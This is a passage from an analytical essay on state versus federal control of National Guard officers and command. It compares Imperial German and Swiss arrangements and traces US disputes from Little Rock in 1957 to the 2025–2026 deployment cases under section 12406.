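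Recognition is the federal government's finding that a state's officer meets national standards for the rank. The officer then receives a federal reserve commission, which now requires the Senate's consent for colonels and generals. Because that takes time, the Secretary may grant temporary recognition for up to a year to an officer who has passed the board, and can withdraw it at any time. The temporarily recognized officer must swear to perform federal duties as if the reserve appointment had already happened.

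Permanent recognition is harder to withdraw. Title 32 keeps the 1933 procedure, in which a board of senior officers investigates. If the board's finding is unfavorable and the President approves it, the officer must leave the Guard. Recognition also ends if the state terminates the appointment.

Many officers reach their next rank by a second route, in which national boards select them from lists of eligible officers without a state first naming them for a vacancy. In July 2025 the Air Reserve Personnel Center's *HQ ARPC announces the CY25 Air National Guard Lieutenant Colonel and Major* reported that such boards had chosen 396 Air Guard officers for lieutenant colonel and 242 for major. This route gives the federal government more say over who is promoted, although the states still control the posts.

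State officers run the drills and the annual camp, mostly at federal expense and to the Army's or Air Force's standards. If a state breaks the rules, the President can still cut off all or part of its Guard's federal money and other aid. The threat is powerful but awkward to carry out, because a cut would weaken a reserve the President may need and would punish a state's whole Guard for what may be one official's decision.

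It is less clear whether Washington can enforce its rules more directly. In the D.C. Circuit's *Association of Civilian Technicians, Inc. v. United States*, members of the Puerto Rico Guard argued that the President's power to "organize, discipline, and govern" the Guard let federal officials enforce discharge procedures there. The federal government took a narrower view of its own authority, which a trial court had accepted as reasonable in 2009. In a separate dispute, the Fifth Circuit denied the President the power to punish individual Texas guardsmen outside national service, according to the Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Court ruling could overturn federal control of the National Guard*.

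### A colonel whom the federal board rejects

Suppose a governor appoints a lieutenant colonel to command a brigade, which is a colonel's post, and the federal board finds the officer unqualified for the higher rank. The board cannot cancel the appointment, but for federal purposes the officer remains a lieutenant colonel, with that rank's pay, reserve commission and seniority. If the President orders the brigade to active duty, the officer enters federal service at that rank, and the Army decides who commands the brigade.

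A candidate with no earlier recognition would lose more. That person would have no federal pay, no reserve commission and no right to go with the brigade when it left the governor's command.

The governor can name somebody else or try again later with the same candidate. If state law allows, the governor can also let the officer hold a colonel's rank on state duty, at the state's expense. Some states also keep a state defense force, a separate body that the President cannot call into federal service, and the officer could take a post there. None of these options makes the officer a colonel in the Army.

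The governor may also leave the officer in the brigade's top post at the lower rank, at least for a time. In a similar case in Michigan, a lieutenant colonel told the Army Board for Correction of Military Records, which reviews soldiers' complaints about their files, that the state had put him in a colonel's post in April 2023 and that he had done a colonel's work for six months before that. He was still waiting for his federal recognition board.

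The federal government can reject the governor's choice of colonel, but it cannot put its own candidate in command of the brigade while the governor controls it, because federal recognition requires a state appointment. If neither the governor nor the board gave way, the brigade would have no recognized colonel, and neither side would have broken the law.

### Disputes of 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes over Guard promotions mostly concern delays and posts, and several show that the states still have considerable power over careers, since no federal test can help an officer whom the state does not put forward. A Pennsylvania officer complained to the Army Board for Correction of Military Records that the state had moved him into an "excess" position in 2020, which blocked his promotion to lieutenant colonel even though he had been selected for it in 2023. In a Connecticut case before the same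 board, the state agreed that an officer was eligible for promotion but reported that its internal board had not chosen him.

Federal delays can also harm officers. One Air Guard officer told the Air Force Board for Correction of Military Records that his state had issued his promotion order in August 2023 and that he had met his federal board. He blamed the National Guard Bureau for a delay that moved him into the other promotion system that October and set back his career. In 2025 another officer asked the Army Board for Correction of Military Records to backdate his promotion to March 2023 and award him back pay. These are mainly the officers' own accounts. The officers describe slow paperwork and do not accuse federal officials of using recognition to punish a governor.

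A recent conflict concerned the removal of an officer. In August 2022 Major General Sheryl Gordon, who led Alabama's Guard, relieved Colonel Douglas DeMaio of command of a fighter wing. Her three-sentence memo gave no reason beyond "for cause." *Alabama Air National Guard wing commander wins appeal after firing* (White, 2026) reports that a federal administrative judge ordered DeMaio's reinstatement with back pay in 2024 and that a panel of federal employment judges upheld the order in August 2026. DeMaio told White he still did not know why he had lost the job.

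The ruling limits a state's control over its officers in a way that the 1916 and 1933 Acts did not. Those laws let the federal government keep out or remove an officer whom a governor wanted, but here a federal body ordered a state to take back a commander whom its general did not want. The judges objected to the missing explanation, however, so their reasoning would still allow a state to remove a colonel if it identifies the order he disobeyed or what else he did wrong.

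Governors are also defending the control over units that Congress gave them in 1933. A law for fiscal year 2025 allowed the transfer of certain Guard units to the Space Force, a federal service, without the governors' consent. A governor can no longer appoint a unit's officers once the unit leaves the Guard. In the National Governors Association's *NGA Sends Letter to Congress on National Guard Authority*, from December 2025, Governors Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma and Wes Moore of Maryland asked Congress to restore the consent requirement or repeal the provision.

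ABC News' *Hegseth blocks promotion of several Navy officers to 1-star rank* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the promotions of several Navy officers whom a selection board had chosen, after intervening in Army promotions as well. These were not Guard promotions, but the same power could matter more to the Guard in future, because a Guard colonel's reserve commission also passes through the Defense Department on its way to the Senate. A Secretary could therefore hold up a governor's choice even after the federal board had found the officer fit.

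## The same division in Germany and Switzerland

Two European federations, the German Empire of 1871 and Switzerland under its 1874 constitution, also combined central rules for drill with local appointment of officers. American governors had lost much of their power to appoint officers through federal funding and federal approval of officers. Most German rulers gave up that power by treaty, while the Swiss cantons kept it into the twenty-first century. In a 1923 dispute, a German state government kept a general in command after the central government had dismissed him.

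### The Emperor's rules and the rulers' officers

The German Empire joined twenty-five states under the King of Prussia, who became Emperor. Each state supplied a contingent to the army. The constitution's military articles (available in English in GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents) put the whole army under the Emperor's command in peace and war. He had to ensure that the contingents were uniform in organization, weapons, the training of the men and the qualifications of officers. He could inspect any contingent at any time and order it to correct its defects. The other contingents modeled their uniforms on Prussia's and received its army orders to follow.

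Under Article 66, the rulers appointed the officers of their own contingents. But the Emperor appointed each contingent's commander, the commanders of fortresses and every officer who led troops from more than one state. A ruler also needed the Emperor's approval to appoint a general. James Madison had tried and failed to add a similar limit on the appointment of generals to the American clause.

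The Emperor's peacetime command made a greater difference. A German colonel appointed by a duke was already under the Emperor, while an American militia colonel first had to be called into federal service. German troops also swore to obey the Emperor unconditionally, which left less doubt about whom they would obey than the National Guard's 1916 oath to obey both the President and the governor.

### Why most rulers gave up the power

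Article 66 applied only "where nothing to the contrary is stipulated by particular conventions." These conventions were military treaties, mostly with Prussia, and some were older than the Empire. Under the usual terms, Prussia absorbed a state's troops into its own army and the Prussian king appointed their officers. The local ruler kept his honors, and the troops kept some local insignia.

Small states had little reason to refuse. The constitution initially set the peacetime army at one percent of the population and charged each state 225 thalers a year per soldier. A duchy of 100,000 people therefore supplied 1,000 men and paid 225,000 thalers a year, whoever chose the officers. A thousand men did not fill a regiment, so a captain in the duke's service would soon have no higher post to move into, while in the Prussian army he could hope to command a division.

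Size does not explain every case. Baden had about 1.4 million people, not many fewer than Württemberg, but its grand duke merged his troops with Prussia's in November 1870. He was a son-in-law of the Prussian king and supported unification. The much smaller duchy of Brunswick did not merge its troops until 1886, after the death of a duke who had refused to sign an agreement.

A history published by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's national archive, counts four contingents after these mergers and gives their strength in 1914.

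| Contingent | Army corps in 1914 | Who appointed the officers | Command in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, with the smaller states | 19 | King of Prussia | Emperor |
| Saxony | 2 | King of Saxony, below the top command | Emperor |
| Württemberg | 1 | King of Württemberg, with the Emperor's consent for the corps commander | Emperor |
| Bavaria | 3 | King of Bavaria | King of Bavaria |

The king of Württemberg kept the right to appoint officers, but Prussian generals led his corps for most of its first two decades.

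Bavaria had bargained for better terms. Prussia wanted it in the new Empire, and Bavaria's nearly five million people could support a complete army. Under Bavaria's treaty of November 1870, its army was a self-contained part of the German army, with its own war ministry and general staff, and came under the Emperor's command only when mobilization began. In return, Bavaria agreed to match the common organization and training and to admit the Emperor's inspectors.

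Bavaria's army was therefore the closest in Germany to the American militia, with central rules, local officers and local command until a call to war. Under the treaty, the King of Bavaria gave the order to mobilize at the Emperor's request, so he could in principle have refused, as Governor Caleb Strong did in 1812. No king tried this, and in August 1914 Ludwig III gave the order at once and his troops went to war under the Emperor.

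### What remained after 1919

Bavaria lost its right to appoint officers after the revolution of 1918 overthrew the German monarchies. In March 1919 a law authorized the Reich president, the new head of state, to dissolve the contingents and create a single national force, the Reichswehr. The state war ministries closed that autumn. The Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and one division, the 7th, replaced Bavaria's three corps.

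The Defense Law of 1921 preserved some local ties. Soldiers were to serve in their home states where possible, under officers from the same state. Each state had a commandant to represent its interests in the army, except Prussia, where the state ministry did this, and the Bavarian troops formed a closed body. Bavaria's soldiers and officers thus had strong local attachments, but the state no longer had the legal power to choose their commanders.

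### Bavaria and General Lossow, 1923

On 26 September 1923 the Reich government called off passive resistance to the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Bavaria's conservative government, expecting unrest on the far right, declared a state of emergency and gave full executive power in the state to Gustav von Kahr, a monarchist official. Berlin misread the move, according to Hürten's collection of documents on the army's part in the crisis, *Das Krisenjahr 1923* (1980). That night the Reich government declared an emergency for the whole country and gave executive power to Defense Minister Otto Gessler, who could delegate it to his regional commanders. The commander in Bavaria was Lieutenant General Otto von Lossow, a Bavarian who had joined the kingdom's army in 1886. Kahr and Lossow now held overlapping emergency powers from two governments.

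Gessler ordered a ban on the *Völkischer Beobachter*, the Nazi Party's newspaper, after it attacked the leaders of the government and the army. Kahr would not allow the ban, and Lossow would not enforce it against Kahr's wishes. On 20 October Gessler dismissed Lossow. In response, the Bavarian government named Lossow Bavarian state commandant and told him to keep leading the division.

It also ordered every soldier in the division to take a new pledge acknowledging that Bavaria, as "trustee of the German people," had taken him into its service until Bavaria and the Reich agreed again. Lossow set the ceremonies for Monday 22 October and had the bands play the German national anthem, to show that Bavaria was not leaving the Reich. He told the troops that the dispute would otherwise have forced them to act against their own state government, which he called intolerable for native Bavarians.

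General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army, telegraphed the Bavarian units that anyone who took the pledge would break his oath to the Reich. He also cut off official contact with Lossow's headquarters. Hürten reports that no unit stationed in Bavaria refused the pledge, and in practice the whole division left the national army. Lossow then asked garrisons throughout Germany to rally to Bavaria's defense, according to *Appeal to Reichswehr* (1923), a Reuters telegram printed in the *Star* of Christchurch, New Zealand. The garrisons did not join him.

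The government in Berlin was legally in the right but could not enforce the law. Gessler soon saw that it could do nothing in Bavaria while Lossow's troops sympathized with Kahr, according to Weimarer Republik e.V., an association that promotes the history of the Weimar Republic. Hürten thinks the army's leaders could not have asked other regiments to march on Munich either.

The dispute supports Edmund Randolph's prediction about the loyalty of state-appointed officers, but in this case that loyalty was dangerous. Bavaria's appointment of Lossow had no legal force, yet it kept him in command because his men accepted it. The soldiers protected a state official with dictatorial powers rather than resisting a tyrant. The quarrel had begun over a newspaper hostile to the republic.

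Local attachment was probably not enough by itself to cause the defiance. The 1921 law also favored home-state soldiers and officers in Saxony, where Communists joined the state government in October 1923. Berlin sent the army against that government and removed it, and Hürten writes that the troops there and in neighboring Thuringia carried out their orders only too willingly. Most officers disliked left-wing state governments but were comfortable with nationalist ones.

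Recruitment strengthened these political loyalties. Days before the pledge, the writer Oswald Spengler had warned Seeckt that volunteers think differently from conscripts and that many had enlisted because of their political convictions. The Bavarian division had also gone further than the rest of the army in illegally training members of political organizations. Even after losing the power to appoint officers, a government could rely on soldiers who had enlisted because they shared its outlook.

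### The putsch and Lossow's change of side

On the evening of 8 November, Adolf Hitler and his armed followers broke into a Munich beer hall where Kahr was speaking. Hitler forced Kahr, Lossow and Hans von Seisser, the head of the state police, into a side room at gunpoint. The three men came out and declared their support for his plan to overthrow the Reich government. Once they were free, they disowned it, and Lossow ordered troops into the city. His subordinates had begun to organize against the putsch before he reached them. The next day the Bavarian police fired on Hitler's marchers and the putsch collapsed.

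The division that had ignored Berlin's orders in October therefore helped to save the Berlin government in November. Cadets at the army's infantry school in Munich, which trained future officers from all over Germany, had joined Hitler. In December Seeckt contrasted their conduct with the unity and obedience of the Bavarian division. Hürten finds this strange, since the division had ignored Seeckt's appeals only weeks earlier and Lossow still commanded it.

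This episode makes it harder to blame local control for endangering the republic, because the cadets did not belong to any state's closed formation. But Lossow was still no defender of the constitution, since he and Kahr had themselves been discussing a nationalist dictatorship in Berlin and objected mainly to Hitler's timing and his claim to lead it. If they had thought the time was right, they could have used the division's obedience for their own coup.

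The two governments settled their dispute in February 1924, when Kahr and Lossow both left office. Berlin agreed to consult Bavaria before removing a state commandant again and to respect the state's reasonable wishes where it could. Bavaria won these concessions by defying Berlin, but it did not regain the right to appoint officers.

### Swiss cantons under federal instruction

In the Sonderbund War of 1847, Swiss cantonal armies fought each other. Seven Catholic cantons had formed a separate league and used their troops against the Confederation. Two others, Neuchâtel and Appenzell Innerrhoden, refused to send the Confederation their contingents, much as the New England governors had refused Madison, and the victors fined them both. The constitution of 1848 strengthened the central government but still relied on contingents from the cantons.

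Switzerland mobilized again in 1870 to guard its borders during the Franco-Prussian War. In a later message to parliament on army reform, the Swiss federal government recalled that this mobilization had exposed the army's defects to everyone (Bundesrat, 1906). Reformers tried to put the whole army under the Confederation in the constitutional revisions of 1872 and 1874, but failed.

The constitution of 1874 adopted a compromise. The Confederation made the military laws, supplied the weapons and took over all instruction of the troops. Article 21 said that units should consist of men from the same canton unless military reasons prevented it. Each canton kept these units up to strength and appointed and promoted their officers, subject to general federal rules.

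Unlike the American states, the cantons did not conduct the training, and they chose officers whom federal instructors had already taught. A canton could commission only men who held a certificate of competence from federal military schools, though it could pass over a man who had one. The certificate requirement resembled federal recognition in the National Guard, except that the Swiss test came before the appointment.

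According to the Bundesrat, the reforms had turned uneven, loosely connected contingents into a single army by 1906. This is some evidence that a country can have uniform training while its regions still choose officers, although the government had reason to praise its own work. Voters had rejected another attempt at full centralization in 1895. The Bundesversammlung's *Militärorganisation der schweizerischen Eidgenossenschaft* (1907), the army law passed by parliament, rested on the constitution of 1874 and left the cantons' right in place.

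The right gave the cantons little power to obstruct the Confederation, which decided how to use the army. During the general strike of November 1918, the Confederation occupied Zurich with troops drawn largely from rural areas, who had less sympathy for the strikers than Zurich's own troops might have had. The Swiss government thus avoided the reluctance to coerce neighbors on which Randolph had relied.

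### How the cantonal units disappeared

The cantons' share of the army shrank without any change to the constitution. They mainly formed infantry, while the Confederation organized the growing technical branches, such as aircraft and tanks. The new constitution of 1999 still let the cantons form units and appoint their officers. But from January 2004 the Army XXI reform, which voters had approved in 2003, cut the army to about half its former size and dissolved the cantonal units. Many cantons could no longer have filled a battalion, and planners wanted to assign soldiers wherever the smaller army needed them. In November 2004 voters approved a wider reform of federal and cantonal duties, which removed the cantons' appointment power from the constitution in 2008.

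### Why the appointing power lasted longer in some places

Dependence on the central government weakened local appointment of officers in all three countries, but at very different speeds. American states needed federal pay and equipment, and small German states could not offer their officers a full career. Bavaria could, and it appointed its own officers until defeat and revolution destroyed the Bavarian state. The Swiss cantons fit this pattern less well, because they relied on the Confederation for both weapons and instruction from 1874 and still appointed officers for another 130 years.

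The outcomes differed partly because each country had a different procedure for taking away the power to appoint officers. A German duke could give it up with a signature. Clause 16 was hard to amend, so Congress worked around it. In Switzerland the change needed a popular vote, and voters had refused full centralization before. Most Swiss officers also served part-time and earned their living as civilians, so a canton did not have to offer them a career.

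The other reason the cantons kept their power to appoint officers longest is that it gave them little control over the army, so the Swiss government had little to gain from abolishing it. The government already taught the officers, certified them and decided where their units went. Bavaria's king had held far more power, including command in peacetime, and Bavaria's later government could still keep a dismissed general in his post for four months.

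## Disputes over command and discipline of the National Guard, 1957 to 2026

In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Little Rock Central High School, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. Three weeks later President Dwight Eisenhower took the Arkansas Guard into federal service, and guardsmen spent most of that school year protecting the nine students.

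### Little Rock and the case against state command

Faubus called out the Guard the night before classes began and said he was preventing violence. His order to the adjutant general, the officer who runs a state's Guard for its governor, put the white schools "off limits to colored students." The Guard enforced the order for more than two weeks.

Like Caleb Strong in 1812, Faubus claimed the right to judge an emergency for himself. When Judge Ronald Davies refused to drop the case against him, Faubus's lawyers walked out of the courtroom. Davies heard the witnesses, found that the students would have entered peacefully if the Guard had let them, and on 20 September forbade Faubus and two Guard officers to obstruct the court's order. There was a precedent in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a Texas governor who had used the Guard to limit oil production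 in defiance of a federal judge. The Court allowed an executive a "range of honest judgment" in dealing with disorder, but held that judges could decide whether he had exceeded it.

Faubus withdrew the Guard that day. On 23 September a mob gathered at the school, and the police took the students out for their safety. Eisenhower then federalized the Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 men, and sent roughly 1,000 regular army paratroopers. Federalizing the whole Guard gave him more troops and stopped Faubus from using them again. The paratroopers escorted the students inside and handed the job to guardsmen during the autumn.

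Little Rock is the strongest case against leaving command to the states because state control had worked much as its defenders promised. The officers were loyal to the state that had appointed them, and the men were attached to their communities. Edmund Randolph had expected militiamen to be reluctant to coerce their neighbors, but in Little Rock most of the neighbors with political power supported using the Guard against the students. If the governor's command had been final, the students could have won in court and still been kept out of the school.

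When command passed from the governor to the president, the guardsmen followed the president's orders. In 1962 Mississippi guardsmen in federal service helped defend federal marshals against rioters at the state university, and in 1963 an Alabama Guard general, Henry Graham, told Governor George Wallace to step aside from a university doorway. Vermont's militia officers had also followed federal orders over their governor's in 1813. But guardsmen did not always carry out their orders with much energy. Melba Pattillo Beals, one of the nine students, recalled in *Warriors Don't Cry* (1994) that the Arkansas guardsmen did less than the paratroopers to stop other students from attacking her.

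Someone outside a state therefore has to be able to take its troops away from a governor who uses them to break the law. Little Rock gives less support to the idea that a President may decide alone when to do this, because Eisenhower was enforcing a court order that a governor had already defied.

### The vaccine order of 2021

The next major dispute was over federal power to discipline guardsmen who were under a governor's command. In August 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the whole military, including the Guard, to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Governor Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma asked him to exempt the state's Guard. In November Oklahoma's new adjutant general, Thomas Mancino, announced that guardsmen under the governor's command did not have to take the vaccine, though they would have to if the President federalized them.

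Austin replied on 30 November that unvaccinated guardsmen could not take part in drills or other Title 32 duty, which the governor commands and the federal government pays for. They would get no federal pay for the drills they missed, and their absences would be unexcused. Oklahoma sued that week. Texas sued in January 2022, and Alaska joined the Texas case.

The federal government had a strong argument that it could set this rule. A President may need the Guard at short notice, and a soldier too ill to deploy is as unready as one who cannot shoot. The military already required nine other vaccines. The drill manual of 1779, which Congress prescribed for the militia in 1792, had a chapter on treating the sick, so the founding generation's "discipline" included care of the sick as well as marching and musketry. Guardsmen also belong to a federal reserve, and Congress may decide whom it pays.

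The governors could answer that Rufus King told the Convention that "disciplining" meant prescribing weapons drill and troop movements, which a vaccine requirement does not do. They could add that if discipline covered every measure that makes soldiers readier for war, the federal government could regulate what part-time soldiers eat or do at weekends. This objection is fair, but it matters less if the requirement falls under Congress's separate power to organize the militia, which includes deciding who must serve. A vaccine requirement looks much like the age limits of 1792 or the physical examination that Congress has required of new Guard officers since 1916.

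The courts disagreed over enforcing the order. In *Oklahoma v. Biden*, Judge Stephen Friot refused in December 2021 to suspend it during the case, reasoning that Congress intended guardsmen to meet federal standards before they were called into federal service. In June 2022 Judge Campbell Barker refused a similar request from Texas and Alaska. Texas appealed, and in *Abbott v. Biden* (June 2023) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, set aside Barker's refusal.

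Judge Andrew Oldham wrote that the President could not punish Texas guardsmen who were not in federal service. He treated punishment as a form of "governing," and clause 16 lets Congress govern only militia in federal service. He read the power to discipline as a power to set standards, not to penalize individuals. Title 32 tells the President to issue the orders necessary to "organize, discipline, and govern" the Guard, but the court declined to read it as granting a power that the Constitution withheld. The federal government could still use funding to pressure a state.

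The Fifth Circuit took James Madison's side of his 1787 argument with King over penalties. But a penalty is hard to tell from a condition. Losing a day's drill pay for refusing a vaccine affects a guardsman much as a fine would, yet the government can say that it only declined to pay for a soldier it could not use. Discharge raises the same problem. Federal boards have been able to remove unfit Guard officers since 1933, a power that is hard to defend if every federal removal is a punishment, but easier to defend if the board decides only whether someone meets the standard for the job.

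By then Austin had withdrawn the order, as Congress required, in January 2023. The Fifth Circuit held that the case was still live and sent it back to Barker to reconsider the request. The ruling therefore did not finally decide the suit, and it binds federal courts in only three states. But it is the fullest modern judgment on what the federal government may do to a guardsman under a governor's command, and it leaves withholding money as the government's remedy, much as in 1916.

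### Guard units trained for civil disturbances

President Donald Trump used the federal power over training in an executive order of 25 August 2025. The order mostly concerned crime in Washington, D.C., but in it he also directed the defense secretary to ensure that every state's Guard was trained, organized and available to help with "quelling civil disturbances." The secretary was to designate guardsmen in each state for rapid mobilization, working with the adjutants general, and was to keep a standing force ready to deploy anywhere in the country.

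In October a National Guard Bureau memorandum set the numbers. Most states had to train 500 guardsmen, for a national total of about 23,500, and have them ready by 1 January 2026. The training covered batons, shields, stun guns and pepper spray. Each state already had a reaction force of up to 500 for emergencies, but the order gave such forces a more specific purpose and connected them to a national plan.

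Crowd-control training is much closer than vaccination to what "discipline" meant in 1787. It teaches troops to move in formation and handle particular weapons, which almost exactly matches King's definition. A governor who dislikes the program cannot easily claim a right to teach something else, because the Supreme Court held in *Perpich* that states may not change the prescribed discipline. If a state does not cooperate, the federal government can threaten to withhold its funding. But the training does not give the President command of the units, so he still needs a governor's agreement or a lawful call to deploy them on the streets.

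Three days after the order, nineteen Democratic governors issued a joint statement calling it an abuse of power to deploy a state's Guard without its governor's request and consent. They objected to deployment but did not say whether they would train the units. A governor has some reason to train them, because the same guardsmen could help with a riot at home.

The program also answers a real criticism, that guardsmen learn the wrong things for police work. Luke William Hunt, a policing scholar and former FBI agent, argues this in Techdirt's *Trump Deploying The National Guard To Fight Crime Blurs The Legal Distinction* (2025). Their ten weeks of basic combat training cover rifles, grenade launchers and guerrilla tactics. He points to Kent State University in 1970, where Ohio guardsmen sent by the governor killed four unarmed students. In 2025, a federal judge, Charles Breyer, also found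 that troops in Los Angeles had received improper training on the limits of their legal authority. Better training should make shootings like Kent State less likely. It would also make the Guard more useful to a President who wants soldiers in a city, so the case for it depends partly on how well the law limits such deployments.

### Section 12406 and the Los Angeles deployment

The law at the center of those disputes is section 12406 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces. As Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, sets out, it applies in three situations:

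- a foreign nation has invaded the United States or there is a danger that it will;
- there is a rebellion against the federal government or a danger of one;
- the President is unable to execute federal law "with the regular forces."

The President may then call as many guardsmen as he considers necessary. His orders "shall be issued through the governors of the States." The section descends from the militia laws of 1903 and 1908, and its three situations closely follow clause 15. Richard Nixon used an earlier version in 1970 to have guardsmen sort mail during a postal strike. According to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*, no President had used the law over a governor's objection before June 2025. Eisenhower and his successors had relied on the Insurrection Act instead. The previous Guard deployment without a governor's permission was in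 1965, when Lyndon Johnson sent Alabama's Guard to protect civil rights marchers at Selma (Fortune, 2025).

On 7 June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump called up 2,000 California guardsmen for 60 days. He soon doubled the number, and about 700 Marines joined them. Governor Gavin Newsom sued. On 12 June Judge Breyer ruled that none of the three situations that allow such a call-up existed and that the order had not gone through the governor. He told the government to return control of the Guard to Newsom.

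A week later three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, unanimously put his ruling on hold. Reason (2025) reports that they rejected the government's main claim, that no court could review the President's decision, but wanted courts to defer to the President. In the passage that Reason quotes, a court may ask only whether his decision was a "colorable assessment of the facts and law," meaning a reasonably arguable one, within a "range of honest judgment." The last phrase is from *Sterling*, which used it to limit governors, and the judges now applied it to the President. They tried to reconcile this limit with *Martin v. Mott*, the 1827 case that called the President's judgment conclusive.

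The government had a good deal of evidence for its position. Protesters had thrown concrete chunks and bottles at federal officers and used a dumpster as a battering ram against a federal building. The judges concluded that Section 12406 does not require that a President "be completely precluded from executing the relevant laws" before he calls up the Guard (quoted in Turley, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Rules for Trump on National Guard Deployment*). If it did, officers would have to lose control of a building before the Guard could help. Judges also see the evidence later than a President does and are not held responsible if an officer dies.

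A critic writing in Reason replied that if partial obstruction is enough, Congress had no need to list invasion and rebellion separately, because any invasion or rebellion stops the President from executing some laws. Immigration officers in Los Angeles also kept making arrests throughout the protests. The wording of the neighboring Insurrection Act strengthens the critic's case. The President may use one part of that act whenever he "considers" that certain conditions exist, but section 12406 refers to his opinion only on the number of troops.

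Other Ninth Circuit judges were uneasy about so much deference. In October 2025 the court declined to rehear the case before a larger panel, and its order in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) includes a critical statement by Judge Marsha Berzon and a dissent by Judge Ronald Gould. The deferential test still bound every trial judge in nine western states, as Breyer acknowledged in a December order for the Northern District of California (2025).

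### The Supreme Court and the "regular forces"

In October 2025 Trump federalized 300 Illinois guardsmen to protect immigration officers and buildings around Chicago, and 200 Texas guardsmen joined them. Judge April Perry temporarily blocked the deployment. The Seventh Circuit let the troops stay in federal service but did not let them patrol, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift the rest of Perry's order.

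Nearly everyone had assumed that the "regular forces" in section 12406 were the civilian officers who usually enforce federal law. Martin Lederman, a law professor, suggested in a brief that they were the regular army. In 1908, Congress had changed the 1903 law's phrase "the other forces at his command" to "regular forces," at a time when "regulars" commonly meant professional soldiers. The justices asked both sides to address the point.

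In *Trump v. Illinois*, on 23 December 2025, the Court refused the government's request by six votes to three. It concluded that "regular forces" likely means the military. On that reading, a President can rely on an inability to execute the laws only where he could lawfully use the military to execute them and the military would not be enough. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids soldiers to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorized it. The government had not identified any such authority for Illinois.

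The government argued that it did not need one, because the guardsmen would only protect federal staff and property, which a President may do under his own constitutional authority. This is a serious argument, since Presidents have long used troops to guard federal buildings, and it would be strange if they had to let a mob burn one. But the Court reasoned that if protecting officers avoids the Posse Comitatus Act because it is not executing the laws, it is hard to see how it can satisfy a section that lets the President call the Guard to execute the laws.

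Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented. He objected that the Court had decided the case on an argument Illinois had not made in the lower courts, and that the Court should have given the President's judgment more respect. Justice Neil Gorsuch also dissented. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but would have ruled more narrowly. He warned that the Court's reading of the law, which grew out of the Militia Clauses, might lead a President to send regular soldiers where he would otherwise have sent guardsmen.

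Newsom's office later said the Court had ruled the Illinois call-up illegal. That slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court was deciding whether to lift a temporary order and said only what the law likely meant. The ruling still had a large practical effect. On 31 December Trump announced that the Guard would leave Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The same day, after the government had dropped its request to keep control of the California Guard, the Ninth Circuit ended its 12 December pause on Breyer's latest order to return those troops to Newsom (case 25-7781). Techdirt's *Appeals Court Tells Trump California National Guard Members Are No Longer His* described this as perhaps inevitable after the Illinois decision.

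### The Ninth Circuit's ruling of October 2026

The government now wanted to end the earlier appeal too. On 14 January 2026, the Ninth Circuit judges in *Newsom v. Trump* (2026) asked both sides whether the case was moot and how the Illinois decision affected it. Nine days later, the Justice Department's lawyers asked to drop the appeal instead (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, *Defendants appellants motion to dismiss*, 2026). California objected, and its *Plaintiffs appellees opposition to motion to dismiss* (2026) cited cases in which courts had refused such requests because the party making them was trying to avoid a ruling.

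California had a practical reason to continue the case after the troops had gone home. If the appeal simply ended, the deferential opinion of June 2025 might survive as a precedent for the next deployment. The government could answer that courts exist to settle live disputes, and that a party that gives up its appeal has accepted defeat. In a separate Ninth Circuit order, Chief Judge Murguia (2026) granted the government's request to dismiss the appeals over Oregon, where Trump had federalized 200 guardsmen despite Governor Tina Kotek's objection. The court refused to do the same in the California case, according to *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (Moore, 2026).

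On 23 October 2026 the court ruled against the President by two votes to one. The same three judges had ruled unanimously for him in June 2025, so at least two of them had changed sides. *Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump's National Guard Deployment to LA Was Unlawful* (2026) puts the number of guardsmen involved at 4,000. Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that the majority upheld Breyer's order and found a violation of the separation of powers. That conclusion follows from clause 15, which gives Congress the power to provide for calling forth the militia, so a President who calls the Guard without meeting the conditions Congress set is using a power he does not have.

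After *Trump v. Illinois*, the government could no longer rely on the June 2025 reading of inability to execute the laws, so it had to argue rebellion. Its best argument was that the law also covers a "danger" of rebellion. That word would be useless if a President had to wait for an armed and organized uprising, and violent crowds trying to stop federal officers from doing their jobs are at least resisting the government's authority. The Ninth Circuit majority disagreed. A press release from Newsom's office, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), quotes the majority's finding that the claim of rebellion was not even "a colorable assessment."

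The majority used the same words as in June 2025 but applied them more strictly. Somin describes the result as limited deference with a restrictive definition of rebellion. He says only that the deployment was "likely" illegal because the appeal concerned a preliminary order, not a final judgment. The ruling came too late to affect the deployment. A President who moves quickly can still keep control of a state's Guard for months while the courts decide, as Trump did from June to December 2025. The limit mainly affects what he can expect in later deployments.

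### What "through the governors" requires

Newsom argued that section 12406 required his consent, because otherwise sending orders through him would be pointless. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written "through the governor" at the top of the June 2025 orders but sent them to California's adjutant general, who passed them on. According to Missoula Current, the government's lawyers replied that this was enough because the adjutant general acts on the governor's behalf.

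In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit largely agreed with the government. As Power Line's *Trump Wins National Guard Case* (2025) explains, the judges distinguished an order issued *through* a governor from one issued *by* him. They added that a mistake in how the order was routed would not take away a President's otherwise lawful power to call the Guard. The judges were predicting the outcome of the appeal, and they turned out to be wrong about the emergency. But the October 2026 decision was about whether the President had grounds for the call, and the earlier reading of "through" is still the most detailed from an appeals court.

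On that reading, a President must send his order to the governor, or to the officer who issues orders in the governor's name, but does not have to wait for the governor to agree. The history supports this, since Congress gave governors no right to refuse when it added the requirement in 1908. Little Rock is the best practical argument for it, since a governor who is using the Guard to defy a court will not consent to losing control of it.

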